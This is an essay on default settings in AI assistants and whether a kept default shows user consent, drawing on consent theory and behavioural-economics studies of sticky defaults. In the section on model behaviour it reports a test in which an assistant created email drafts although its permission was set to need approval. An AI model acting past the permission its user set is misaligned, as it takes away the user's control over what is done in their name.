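# Default settings in AI assistants and the meaning of user consent

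## What defaults and consent are, and where AI assistants set defaults

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. A new phone rings with the tone its maker chose until the owner chooses another, and a magazine subscription renews every year until the subscriber cancels. AI assistants, the chatbots and software agents that write, search, shop and keep calendars for people, have many defaults. The company behind an assistant sets some of them before the user arrives. Others start in conversation, when the user agrees to a small offer and the assistant keeps acting on that agreement for months. People tend to leave defaults alone. Behavioural economists have studied why, and philosophers and lawyers have studied what it takes to agree to something. Their work gives good reason not to treat a setting that is still on as a sign that the user agrees to it.

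Suppose an assistant with access to a user's calendar offers to decline meeting requests on Friday afternoons, and the user types "sure". Eight months later the assistant is still declining them, including some from a manager who arrived long after the exchange. The assistant did what it offered to do, and the user did say yes, but it is much harder to say whether the user has agreed to what is happening now.

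### Ways of arranging a choice

A setting is opt-in if it stays off until the user turns it on, and opt-out if it stays on until the user turns it off. A shop that sends its newsletter only to customers who tick an empty box runs an opt-in list. If the box is already ticked, the list is opt-out. Customers who read the form can get either result in either shop, so the difference affects only those who don't read it. Countries make the same choice about organ donation. Some count only people who register as donors, while others count everyone who has not registered an objection.

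In an active choice, the user must pick an option and no option starts out selected. A ticket machine that will not go on until the passenger presses "single" or "return" works this way. Apple came close to it in September 2026 with iOS 27, its new iPhone software. Anyone who turns on the new Siri AI, as Miller (2026) describes in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, meets a setup screen about sharing recordings and text to improve Apple's models, with two answers to choose from: "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Sharing is opt-in, since it stays off without a yes, but the screen also puts the question to every user directly. ("Not Now" is an odd sort of no. It leaves Apple free to ask again.)

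Even an active choice has a default, which is what happens if the person doesn't choose. A passenger who walks away from a ticket machine, for example, gets no ticket. A designer can make inaction rare or harmless, but still has to decide what it will lead to.

Choice architecture is the broader term for the way someone arranges and presents options, including which one is the default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined it in 2008. A cafeteria that moves fruit to eye level and cake to the bottom shelf changes its choice architecture without taking anything off the menu. In software, choice architecture includes the order and wording of buttons and the number of screens a user must go through to reach a setting.

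### What consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A stranger who walks into a house uninvited wrongs the owner, but a guest does not, because the owner has agreed to the visit. In *The Logic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd describes this as a capacity that "turns trespasses into dinner parties". She had earlier written, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), that by consenting a person creates rights for others and removes barriers to what they may do.

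Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in releasing someone from a duty, so a person can say yes without releasing anyone. For consent to be valid, the person must usually be competent to decide, have the relevant information, agree voluntarily, and express that agreement through some intentional act. Bioethicists commonly count five conditions because they split information into what the other side discloses and what the person understands. Dougherty gives an example of invalid consent for each of the first three conditions. In the first, a patient agrees to an operation after a physician gives him a sedative that dulls any concern about risk. In the second, a patient agrees to have his prostate removed, but the physician doesn't mention that this causes sterility. In the third, an innocent detainee agrees to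 join a research study because an officer threatens him with prison if he refuses.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires an outward act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent in medicine seems to require some outward expression, whether a signature or simply not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Hurd holds that consent is, morally, a state of mind and requires no observable conduct. The difference matters when a user has said nothing about a default for months, though even those who count silence as consent attach conditions to it.

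According to the encyclopedia, one person consents to another's doing something *under a certain description*. What the assistant is doing in month eight could be described as declining meetings on Friday afternoons, declining them until further notice, or declining them no matter who asks. The user said "sure" to a sentence on a screen, and it is unclear which of these descriptions that sentence conveyed.

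The Friday case looks weakest on the information condition. The user was competent, and nobody applied any pressure. But suppose the user thought the offer covered only a busy month, and the assistant set up a permanent rule without saying so. As Dougherty reports it, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) sets fairly light requirements: a person must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to. A user who thought the offer was for a month does not meet the last requirement. Dougherty adds that if someone had a duty to help you decide, and you said yes *because* they failed in it, they cannot appeal to your yes. On that test, whether the assistant can appeal to the user's yes depends on whether the user would have answered differently if told "every Friday, until you tell me to stop".

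Dougherty intends these claims to hold outside medicine, though the stakes are lower for a missed meeting than for an operation. The encyclopedia ties the strict requirement to substantial interventions and allows that its parts may vary in stringency. A calendar rule should not require a signed form, but it still matters who agreed to it, what exactly they agreed to, and what they knew at the time.

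### Where assistants have defaults

**Product settings.** The most familiar defaults are those the company sets in an assistant's settings menu. One of them determines whether the company may use a person's conversations to train its models. Christakis reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Claude was the last of the five to adopt this default, in September 2025, through what Stanford University (2025) described as a quiet change to its terms of service. Christakis also found that with at least two of the five providers, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the opt-out for that whole conversation, without a warning.

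Memory is the store of facts that an assistant carries from one conversation to the next. Its controls are separate from the training controls, and deleting a chat does not erase the facts saved from it, as Notebookcheck's *What AI secretly remembers about you and how to make it forget* explains. One setting can also change the effect of another. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, Christakis notes, it turned ad personalisation on by default, and for users with memory on, the selection of ads draws on past chats and stored memories. Someone who had accepted memory as a convenience now had it used to select advertisements, even though they had not changed any settings.

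Software updates can change defaults for people who have already chosen their settings. New AI features seem to come with every update, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital rights group EFF. The security researcher Will Dormann (2026) posted that iOS 27 no longer had a single switch for Apple's AI features, and that upgrading turned those features back on for people who had turned them off. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the features being on is evidence only that those users upgraded.

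Google supplied a better documented case. In the summer of 2026 it told users by email that it would begin training models on their search history and on data from services such as Maps and Translate. Many people missed the email, whose subject line did not mention AI, according to Smalley (2026), in *Google to stop blocking search history*. They did nothing, as before, but doing nothing now meant allowing the training. Users who noticed could refuse only by giving up their search history. Tying the two decisions together was a form of choice architecture that discouraged refusal. On 30 November the company announced a separate switch in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026), so that users can keep the history and refuse the training. The Gemini app is getting a similar switch, which should end the same forced trade-off there, according to McNeal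 (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*.

Even a diligent user often cannot look up what the defaults are. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies and found 788 documented settings and actions. The documentation gave the default state for only 40% of them, and for 19% of the opt-outs that users must request from the company. The audit covers only documentation, so a user looking at the actual switch may learn more, but an undocumented default is a poor basis for informed consent.

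**Behaviour chosen for the model.** Other defaults never appear in a menu. A developer has to decide what the assistant does when its instructions don't cover a situation, above all whether it should act or ask. Kochar and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now begins interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) approves its actions instead of the user. They built a travel-booking prototype with the opposite default, in which the agent must ask first if the user has stated no preference about a type of action.

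Users can be asked this question directly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave participants three answers, "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never", for situations such as paying a necessary fee of under $40, buying an optional pass nobody had requested, or permanently deleting an old record. This turns a hidden default into an active choice, but it helps only if the assistant then does as the user said. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a test in which Claude's permission for creating email drafts was set to "Needs approval", but a logged request from Claude indicated that creating a draft needed no approval. The researchers reproduced the violation at least three times in June and July 2026. A user who had looked at that setting and kept it would have agreed to something different from what the assistant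 did.

Many of these defaults are too small for anyone to write a setting for. The user who said "sure" did not specify whether Friday afternoon starts at noon or at one, whether a refusal should propose another time, or whether a request from the head of the company should be treated like any other meeting request. The assistant decides these details, and the user may never find out how.

**Routines built from the user's answers.** A routine is something an assistant does repeatedly without asking each time, and it can be based on very little information. In another prototype by Kochar and colleagues, a user mentions in one session being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in a later session. Unless the user has set a preference against it, the assistant recalls the earlier session and uses it to build a model of the user. The user never asked for restaurants to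 be filtered, but may well welcome it.

The Friday routine goes further, because it sends refusals to other people. By typing "sure", the user reversed the default. If they do nothing, the assistant now declines a request instead of leaving it in the calendar to be answered. The user actively agreed once and has not acted since. Because the user helped to make this default, it has a better claim to consent than a box some company ticked in advance. How much better depends on what the "sure" covered and for how long.

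### Why nobody can do without defaults

None of this makes defaults a trick. The audit's 788 controls work out at about 26 per product, so a person with three assistants could face nearly eighty decisions before asking any of them a question. Most people would decide badly by the twentieth. A good default gives them what they would have picked anyway and costs them nothing. (Whether a company may use defaults to steer people, and towards what, is a matter of long dispute.)

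Medical ethics has faced a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deciding everything oneself can mean tortuous deliberation and more blame for one's mistakes. It quotes a character in Plato who mocks a doctor for lecturing his patient, since the sick man wants to get well, not to become a doctor. Bioethicists tend to frown on carte blanche consent, which lets the physician do whatever he or she thinks best, and prefer consent to specific things. But consent can only be so specific, and the encyclopedia describes one kind of delegation as fairly easy to accept, in which the physician decides unless the patient asks to take back control. The Friday routine looks a lot like this. If the user had to approve every refusal, the routine would save little effort over declining the meetings by hand.

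### What a kept default could show

Whether keeping a default shows consent depends partly on how well it indicates that the user wants the setting. Keeping a default is evidence of wanting it only to the extent that people who want it keep it more often than people who don't. In a hypothetical group of a hundred users with the Friday routine, suppose half would want it if they stopped to think, and all fifty of them keep it. If forty of the other fifty also keep it, because they are busy or have forgotten about it, then fifty of the ninety users who still have the routine want it. That is 56%, only slightly more than the 50% in the original group. If only five of the other fifty keep it, the figure is 91%. Leaving a default unchanged can therefore be strong evidence of wanting it or almost none, and we can't tell which from that alone.

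A user can want something without having agreed to it. I may be happy for a neighbour to borrow my ladder, but he should still ask. People also consent to things they do not want, such as dental work. So even an assistant that could read its user's wishes perfectly would not thereby have the user's consent. For a kept default to amount to consent, either keeping it must itself count as an act of agreement, or the user's original "sure" must still count as consent eight months later.

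## How strongly defaults hold, and why people put off changing them

Since the early 1990s, behavioural economists have counted how many people keep the defaults they are given for pensions, car insurance, organ donation and green electricity. Many of these defaults are sticky, meaning that many people keep them even though they would choose otherwise if they considered it. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of calendar assistant users who keep a routine they don't want.

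### The size of the effect

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, more than half of them from one trial of electricity tariffs in Germany. Each dataset compared opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the outcome is an amount, such as a donation, an effect of this size puts the average person in the opt-out group above about three quarters of the opt-in group. Where people could only say yes or no, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

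That second figure has an implication for individuals. Suppose 40% of people join a scheme when they have to tick a box and 67% join when they have to untick it. Then at least 27 in every 100 people would end up with whichever option was preselected, so their final setting would be a result of the form's design and no evidence of what they prefer.

To tell whether an opt-in or an opt-out default comes closer to what people want, researchers need a third group that chooses with nothing preselected. Johnson and Goldstein included such a group in a well-known 2003 online experiment on organ donation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose. In this experiment, the opt-out default gave nearly the same result as an active choice, while many willing donors stayed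 with the opt-in default and were left unregistered.

Results varied widely between studies around the average of 27 points. Jachimowicz and colleagues report an I² of 98%, which means that almost all the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets and no clear effect in ten. In the other two, people chose an option less often when it was preselected. Anyone who sets a new default therefore can't count on an effect close to the average.

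To find out why the results differ so much, the researchers had two trained coders rate how much each default was likely to work through endorsement, endowment and ease. Endorsement means people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Endowment means they treat the preselected option as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. Ease is the effort they save by keeping the default. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated high on endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. Accounting for these ratings and the subject of each study reduced I² only to 92%.

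Effort may still matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about their own finding, because the ratings were rough and the studies hardly varied how hard it was to switch. Outside experiments, the difficulty of switching varies a great deal. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Other research suggests that such changes have large effects. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), interventions that changed the effort involved had the largest average effect of six types, at d = 0.52.

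### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing any option. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 estimates of the effects of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Two replies in the same journal argued that this was far too high because of publication bias. If researchers publish the experiments that worked and not the others, the average of published results will overstate the effect.

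Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this with a method that combines several statistical models, and the average effect fell to 0.04. For "structure" interventions, the class that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Both estimates have wide margins of error that reach down to zero. The researchers call the evidence for this class undecided, so their title overstates what they found about it.

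In the other reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as an exception to the title's claim, but their only source for the exception is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no independent support.

Others objected to the averaging itself. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked up the most extreme food studies in the Mertens data. In one, a cafeteria served larger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it (d = 3.08). In another, a menu listed its vegetarian dishes in a separate section and fewer people chose them (d = −0.24). The average of the two is 1.42, which describes neither result. The bloggers think it implausible that the true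 average is zero, because then either large effects such as those of organ donation defaults would have to be unreal, or other nudges would have to backfire badly enough to cancel them out. They suggest that the bias could even understate the effect of defaults, since few researchers will bother to show again that defaults work. Jachimowicz and colleagues had found a hint of this in their own data, where one standard test suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. They warn that their checks for bias should be read cautiously when results vary this much.

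*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 reassessment from Replication Index, attributes the near-zero averages to the correction models' assumption that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and the results went unpublished. The published results would look much the same without these hidden failures if most nudges had a small effect and some had a large one. A method that avoids the assumption gives an average of d = 0.37 for the positive results, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60.

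This analysis doesn't examine defaults separately, but the assumption looks especially doubtful for them. If it held, preselecting an option would put people off about as often as it attracts them, but only two of the 58 datasets showed people being put off.

Nobody in this dispute corrected the default studies separately for publication bias, so the average effect of defaults is still uncertain and may well be lower than 0.68. However, the belief that defaults *can* have large effects doesn't depend on the average. In a single randomised experiment in Afghanistan, researchers found a difference of forty points among several hundred employees. Publication bias can hide the settings where defaults do little, but it could hardly have produced a difference that large.

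### Effort and postponement

Inertia is staying with a default because of effort, postponement or inattention, regardless of one's preferences. Effort alone is a weak explanation for most sticky defaults. Suppose a setting causes $1 worth of annoyance a day, and finding and changing it takes $5 worth of effort. The benefit of changing it exceeds the effort in less than a week, so a user who expects to keep the assistant for months should make the change. Pension defaults can involve much larger losses. By one estimate, a worker on $40,000 whose employer adds 50 cents to every dollar saved gives up $1,200 by staying at a default contribution of zero. The effort of filling in a form is unlikely to explain a loss that large.

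Postponement explains much more. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that a small immediate inconvenience can keep people from a much larger benefit if they give extra weight to today and don't expect to do the same tomorrow. Economists call this extra weight present bias.

Let b be the weight a person gives to anything that happens after today. If b = 0.8, a dollar tomorrow counts for 80 cents, and so does a dollar next month. Let k be the effort of changing the setting and g the daily gain from having changed it, starting the day after the change. The user compares acting today with acting tomorrow. Effort counts in full if it comes today, but only as b × k if it comes tomorrow, so waiting seems to save k(1 − b). Waiting also loses one day's gain, which lies in the future and so counts as b × g. The user therefore postpones whenever

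k(1 − b) > b × g

With k = $5, b = 0.8 and g = $1, the left side is $1.00 and the right side is 80 cents, so waiting comes out 20 cents ahead. The calculation is the same every day, so the user keeps planning to change the setting tomorrow without ever deciding to keep it. After three months, putting off $5 of effort has cost the user about $90.

Long delays depend on the mistaken belief about tomorrow. A user with the same b of 0.8 who knows their own habits would accept a delay of one day, which costs 80 cents and seems to save a dollar, but not two days, which costs $1.60. Because they know that putting the change off could lead to a longer delay, they change the setting today or tomorrow.

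When b = 0.8, people postpone a change if the effort is worth more than four days of the gain. Making a setting easier to change therefore helps, and at $3 of effort the user in the example would act at once. But it helps less when little is at stake. If a default costs its user two cents a day, ten cents of effort is enough to block the change indefinitely. Many of an assistant's defaults matter about that little, such as whether it proposes another time when it declines a meeting. A user can be mildly annoyed by dozens of these defaults and intend to change them all, but never change any.

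### Inattention

The user in that example thinks about the setting every day, but many people never think about a setting, and others notice it only now and then. Suppose that 34% of users never notice a particular setting (the figure from the search-engine experiment described below) and that each of the rest has a 5% chance of noticing it in any given week (a figure made up for illustration). Suppose too that anyone who notices an unwanted setting changes it immediately. After 26 weeks, the chance that someone in the second group still hasn't noticed the setting is 0.95^26, or about 26%. Among users who don't want the setting, the share who still have it is then 34% plus 26% of the other 66%, or about 51%.

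The same calculation applies to a hundred users, half of whom want the setting, as in the earlier Friday routine example. All fifty who want it keep it.

| Time since the setting began | Share of those who don't want it who still have it | Share of everyone who still has it who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 88% | 53% |
| 13 weeks | 68% | 60% |
| 26 weeks | 51% | 66% |
| 52 weeks | 39% | 72% |
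| No time limit | 34% | 75% |

A default that has lasted a year is better evidence that its user wants it than one that has lasted a month, because more of the unwilling users have had time to notice it and change it. But the likelihood that the user wants it never rises above 75%, because some unwilling users never notice the default. At eight months, the age of the Friday routine, the likelihood would be about 69%, or lower if some of those who noticed put off changing it.

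### A savings account in Afghanistan

When someone keeps a default setting, an observer can't tell whether the reason is the effort of changing it, postponement or inattention. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which was introducing a savings account for its staff. The 949 employees were randomly assigned a default contribution of either 5% of salary or nothing, and could change it at any time to anything from zero to 10%. They were also randomly assigned a company match of 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved over six months.

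After two months, 28% of the employees who had started at zero were saving, compared with 68% of those who had started at 5%. To get the same increase with money, the company would have had to add 50% to everyone's savings. Among employees who were offered no such bonus, the default accounted for almost all of the saving: 1% saved if they had started at zero, and 48% if they had started at 5%.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. The lottery was public, so nobody had reason to take a starting rate as the company's advice, and only 6 of 472 employees actively moved to 5%. Employees could switch easily by calling, visiting, emailing or texting the personnel department, and 87% of employees in a follow-up survey said they fully understood how the account worked.

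Inattention also explained little. Employees received a text every payday showing how much had gone into savings. When the researchers sent 224 of them an extra reminder with their current rate and the number to call to change it, six changed it.

Offering a consultation worked better. The researchers had the personnel department offer 469 employees a telephone session about their options, and 54 of them (11.5%) changed their rate. Almost all of the 54 had asked for help working out how much they would end up with at different rates. The obstacle for these people seems to have been thinking through the decision, since calling the department took no more effort than before.

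To measure present bias, the researchers had employees choose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, with real money. Employees with strong present bias (b = 0.67) were 9 percentage points more likely to stay at their default than those who put extra weight on the future (b = 1.36). From this and the consultations, Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that present bias and the mental effort of planning drive much of the effect. The evidence supports this, but not very strongly. Their measure of present bias accounts for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed, and most of the employees who were offered the consultation changed nothing, though some may have been happy where they were.

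How many were happy became clearer at the end of the trial. The company withdrew all bonuses and required every employee to say whether they wanted to go on saving. Take the employees who had started at zero with no bonus. In the first two pay periods, one of the 161 had opted in. When they had to choose, 34% said yes to saving on the same terms. They had had six months to get used to the idea, so not all of them would have said yes at the start. Even so, anyone who had taken their inaction as a sign that they didn't want to save would have been wrong about a third of them. (Starting at 5% also made people more willing to go on saving, which is a sign that a default can change what people want.)

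### Google users moved to Bing

Choosing a savings rate takes some working out, whereas most people know which search engine they like. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,354 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Of these, 1,461 stayed to the end and met the study's conditions. The part most relevant to inertia involved 136 people who normally used Google. The researchers offered them $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. They were given no instructions after that.

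Switching back took a minute in the browser's settings, and nearly all of these people had chosen to use Google before. Yet those who had accepted the money still made 66% of their searches on Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Asked why, 38% of the people who had stayed with Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. At most a few dozen people can have answered, so these percentages are approximate. Still, they show that roughly as many people kept Bing out of inertia as because they liked it.

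A second group provides a check that doesn't rely on self-reports. The researchers offered to pay its members to use Bing for two weeks and then made them choose a search engine. They too had tried Bing, but they couldn't keep it through inertia. By the end, Bing had 22% of this group's searches, compared with 40% across the whole group that had been left alone. Part of that gap arises because fewer people accepted the two-week offer. Among people who accepted their group's offer, the shares were 35% and 46%. This comparison probably understates inertia, since people willing to use Bing for two weeks likely mind it less than people who agree to two days.

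Allcott and colleagues estimate from these differences that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, with a range of 20% to 41%. The others have an 82% chance of thinking about their search engine in any two-week period. The estimated cost of switching is negligible, at 0.4 cents per two weeks. But the model doesn't account for procrastination, so it can't distinguish users who kept meaning to switch back and never did from those who never noticed. The 34% may therefore include some procrastinators.

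Sometimes, though, people keep a default because they want it. The researchers asked another group of Google users which search engine they would like as their default, and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% moved to Bing. Among Bing users in the same position, 14% moved to Google. Google is the default in Chrome and Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge, so both groups had mostly kept what they were given. Keeping the default was simply much better evidence of preference in Google's case. (It was a preference based on limited experience. Of the Google users who were paid to try Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when asked to choose.)

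Inattention mattered less in the Afghan experiment, where reminders did almost nothing, than in the American one, where forgetfulness explained a good part of the effect. This is most likely because the decisions differed. The Afghan employees knew about the account but had trouble deciding how much to save, and a reminder doesn't help with that. The searchers already knew what they liked and only had to remember to switch.

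An assistant has defaults of both kinds. Someone reminded of the Friday routine can probably say at once whether they still want it. Deciding whether to let a company train its models on one's conversations is more like the savings decision, because the user has to work out what they would lose by agreeing and what, if anything, they would gain. Reminding users that this setting exists may achieve little, even with people who would refuse if someone explained it to them.

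### Where defaults give way

Defaults are weaker when the cost of keeping them is visible and arrives on a particular date. Many American employers use auto-escalation, which raises an employee's pension contribution every year unless the employee opts out. An influential early study reported that about 85% of employees accept auto-escalation when it is the default, but most of its data ended before the first increase was due. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) checked whether contributions went up when the date came. At five firms, only 40% of the employees still working there escalated on the first date. In a wider set of 21 pension plans, the figure was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, it was around 60% in each of the first three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees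 in their sample may have been more aware of each date.

They also found that the effect of a default can shrink over time even if few people opt out. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, and auto-escalation by 0.2%. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over the years and partly caught up. Some employees left their jobs early, lost some of the employer's contributions and withdrew their savings. Studies that measure a default's effect after only a few months can miss these changes.

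Defaults also seem to have less effect when people take longer to decide. White and colleagues gave online workers a small bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. For some, donating was the default, and for others keeping the money was. The default had a marked effect when people decided quickly, in some experiments because they had only two seconds, but little or none when they took longer. White and colleagues also list earlier studies of slower decisions in which defaults did nothing or backfired. In one, 75% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when they had to opt in, but only 52% accepted it when they had to opt out.

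However, their list also includes pension enrolment, where the default works well even though people have weeks to decide. People may still spend less than five minutes on the decision. They spend about two seconds on a pop-up that interrupts them, and even less on most of the defaults in an assistant's settings menu, because they never open the menu.

How strongly people feel probably matters too, although Jachimowicz and colleagues could only propose this as a topic for future research. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that people are more susceptible to a nudge if they already wanted the option it favours. If this holds for defaults, the people a default influences will tend to be those who already leaned towards it or didn't much care, and few will be firmly opposed. Keeping a default would then be reasonable evidence that a user doesn't strongly object to it, but poor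 evidence that they would have chosen it.

### One per cent of Firefox users

All this makes it hard to interpret the figure that companies most often have, the share of users who turned something off. In 2026, after users protested against its plans for AI, Mozilla added a control that turns off all the AI features in its Firefox browser. In the following months about 1% of users turned everything off and 3% turned off particular features, according to Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*. Effort can't have been much of an obstacle, since Mozilla describes the control, in a post quoted by Reece (2026), as a single toggle in the browser's General Settings.

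The share of users who opt out of AI features in their browser is the share who would rather have them off, multiplied by the fraction of those people who get round to it. An opt-out rate of 1% could therefore mean that 1% of users object and all of them act, that 10% object and one in ten acts, or that 50% object and one in fifty acts, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone is content with the features. Enzor-DeMeo also warns against that conclusion, citing a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The survey doesn't settle the question either, because distrusting companies is different from wanting a browser feature off.

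Both experiments produced a figure close to Mozilla's. Of the Google users who had to pick a search engine, 1.2% left the default. Because all of them had to choose, the rest probably preferred Google, at least based on what they knew of Bing. In Afghanistan, one employee in 161 left the default unprompted, but a third of that group wanted something else when the company asked. Mozilla's figure is more comparable to the Afghan one, because nobody had asked Mozilla's users either. The 1% who turned everything off clearly wanted it off. To learn what the others want, Mozilla could show a random sample of them the same switch with neither position selected and count how many choose "off".

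## Why a default reads as advice and comes to feel like one's own choice

Inertia explains why people keep a default they never think about or keep meaning to change. But defaults also influence people who consider the options before choosing. In the meta-analysis of default studies, the effect was larger where people could take the default as advice or feel that it was already theirs.

### A recommendation nobody wrote down

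Reading a default as advice, or implied endorsement, involves some reasoning about whoever set it. For example, a new employee finds a contribution of 5% already filled in on her pension form. She reasons that whoever picked the number probably knows more about pensions than she does and had little reason to pick one that was bad for most of the staff, so she leaves it alone. This may take her two seconds, but it is still an inference, and it is sensible if she is right about her employer.

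*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) concludes from four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving that defaults work partly because policymakers can reveal their attitudes through the default they choose. *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) cites a field study in which about a third of employees who had stayed with their company's default retirement plan said they thought it was the recommended one.

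People can even see advice where their employer meant to give none. One successful savings programme let employees who had turned down a pension plan that started immediately commit to saving more after a future pay rise. When other researchers instead offered employees a direct choice between saving now and saving later, total contributions fell. Krijnen and colleagues think these employees inferred that saving was not very urgent because their employer was happy to let them delay it, and a follow-up laboratory experiment supported this explanation.

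Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a default should count as advice:

odds that the option suits me, once I see it preselected = odds beforehand × (chance of preselection if it suits me ÷ chance of preselection if it doesn't)

Suppose the new employee has no idea whether 5% suits her, so she starts at even odds. She thinks her employer would preselect 5% in 80% of the cases where it suited someone like her and in 20% of the cases where it didn't. Seeing the default therefore multiplies her odds by four, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. By the same reasoning, a colleague who has done the sums and thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that 5% suits him ends up at 17%, and changes the number. This is consistent with two findings that Krijnen and colleagues report. Retirement defaults have more influence on people with little financial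 knowledge, and laboratory participants follow a default more readily when researchers have made them *feel* less knowledgeable.

### When people distrust whoever set the default

The ratio depends on the setter's motives. If a shop preselects whatever earns it the most, whether or not it suits the customer, the ratio is 1 and the customer learns nothing from the default. But suppose a customer thinks the shop preselects 60% of the options that are bad for him and 30% of those that are good. The ratio is then one half, and if he first gave the option a 50% chance of being good for him, seeing it preselected lowers that to 33%, which gives him a reason to pick something else.

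In *The Skeptical Shopper*, Brown and Krishna (2004) predicted that defaults could backfire. They argued that shoppers use what they know about how sellers behave, so a default's effect depends on what they think the seller wants. In a study that Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) describe in *Framing the Default*, participants chose products such as music keyboards, and some also read that the seller was in financial trouble and might go out of business. Those participants were more likely to switch away from the default, and the default effect disappeared.

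Something similar seems to have happened across the Netherlands in the autumn of 2016, after the lower house of parliament narrowly passed a bill to make everyone an organ donor unless they objected. Over the next month, about 40 times as many people registered as non-donors as in earlier months. Krijnen and colleagues think many of them saw the bill as an attempt to coerce them. The publicity alone could have prompted people to register a refusal they had never got round to, but some of those who refused had previously agreed to donate and withdrew their consent. The spike was temporary and came before the bill became law.

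The suspicion may still arise when there is no default. In the early 1990s, Virginia and Texas began requiring people to state a decision about organ donation when they applied for or renewed a driving licence, and refusals also rose markedly there. An active choice has no preselected option that people could read as advice, but they can still wonder why they are being pressed for an answer.

### What a person would lose by switching

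A default can also become the reference point from which people count gains and losses. They weigh losses from that point more heavily than gains of the same size, a tendency economists call loss aversion.

Suppose a user values the convenience of having an assistant's memory on at c and the privacy of having it off at p, and counts losses L times as heavily as gains. If memory is on by default, switching it off means losing c to gain p, so the user keeps it on whenever L × c > p. If memory is off by default, switching it on means losing p to gain c, so the user keeps it off whenever L × p > c. The user therefore keeps whichever setting is the default as long as c and p are each less than L times the other.

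With L = 2, c = 3 and p = 4, a user who starts with the assistant's memory on would give up something that feels like 6 to gain 4, and so leaves it on. If the same user started with memory off, they would give up something that feels like 8 to gain 3, and so would leave it off. This user has thought about the setting and isn't putting off the decision, yet would keep either default. Without loss aversion, they would want memory off.

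According to query theory, a psychological explanation of default effects, people think first of reasons to keep the default, and those reasons count for more than later ones. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) tested this in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* by asking 390 people to choose amenities for an imaginary apartment and list their reasons. People who listed reasons after choosing gave more in favour of the premium versions when those were the default, though they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Among people who listed reasons first, the difference was less than half as large.

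A reference point doesn't always influence choices strongly. Chandrashekar and Fillon asked 1,072 Americans to choose between a job paying $600 a week with 20 days' holiday and one paying $630 with 10 days. Some were told to imagine that they already had one of the jobs and could move to the other. This had only a limited effect on which job people preferred, and no effect on a similar choice between two medications. But an imaginary job may be easier to give up than something a user has really had, such as eight months of free Friday afternoons.

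### Earlier choices as defaults

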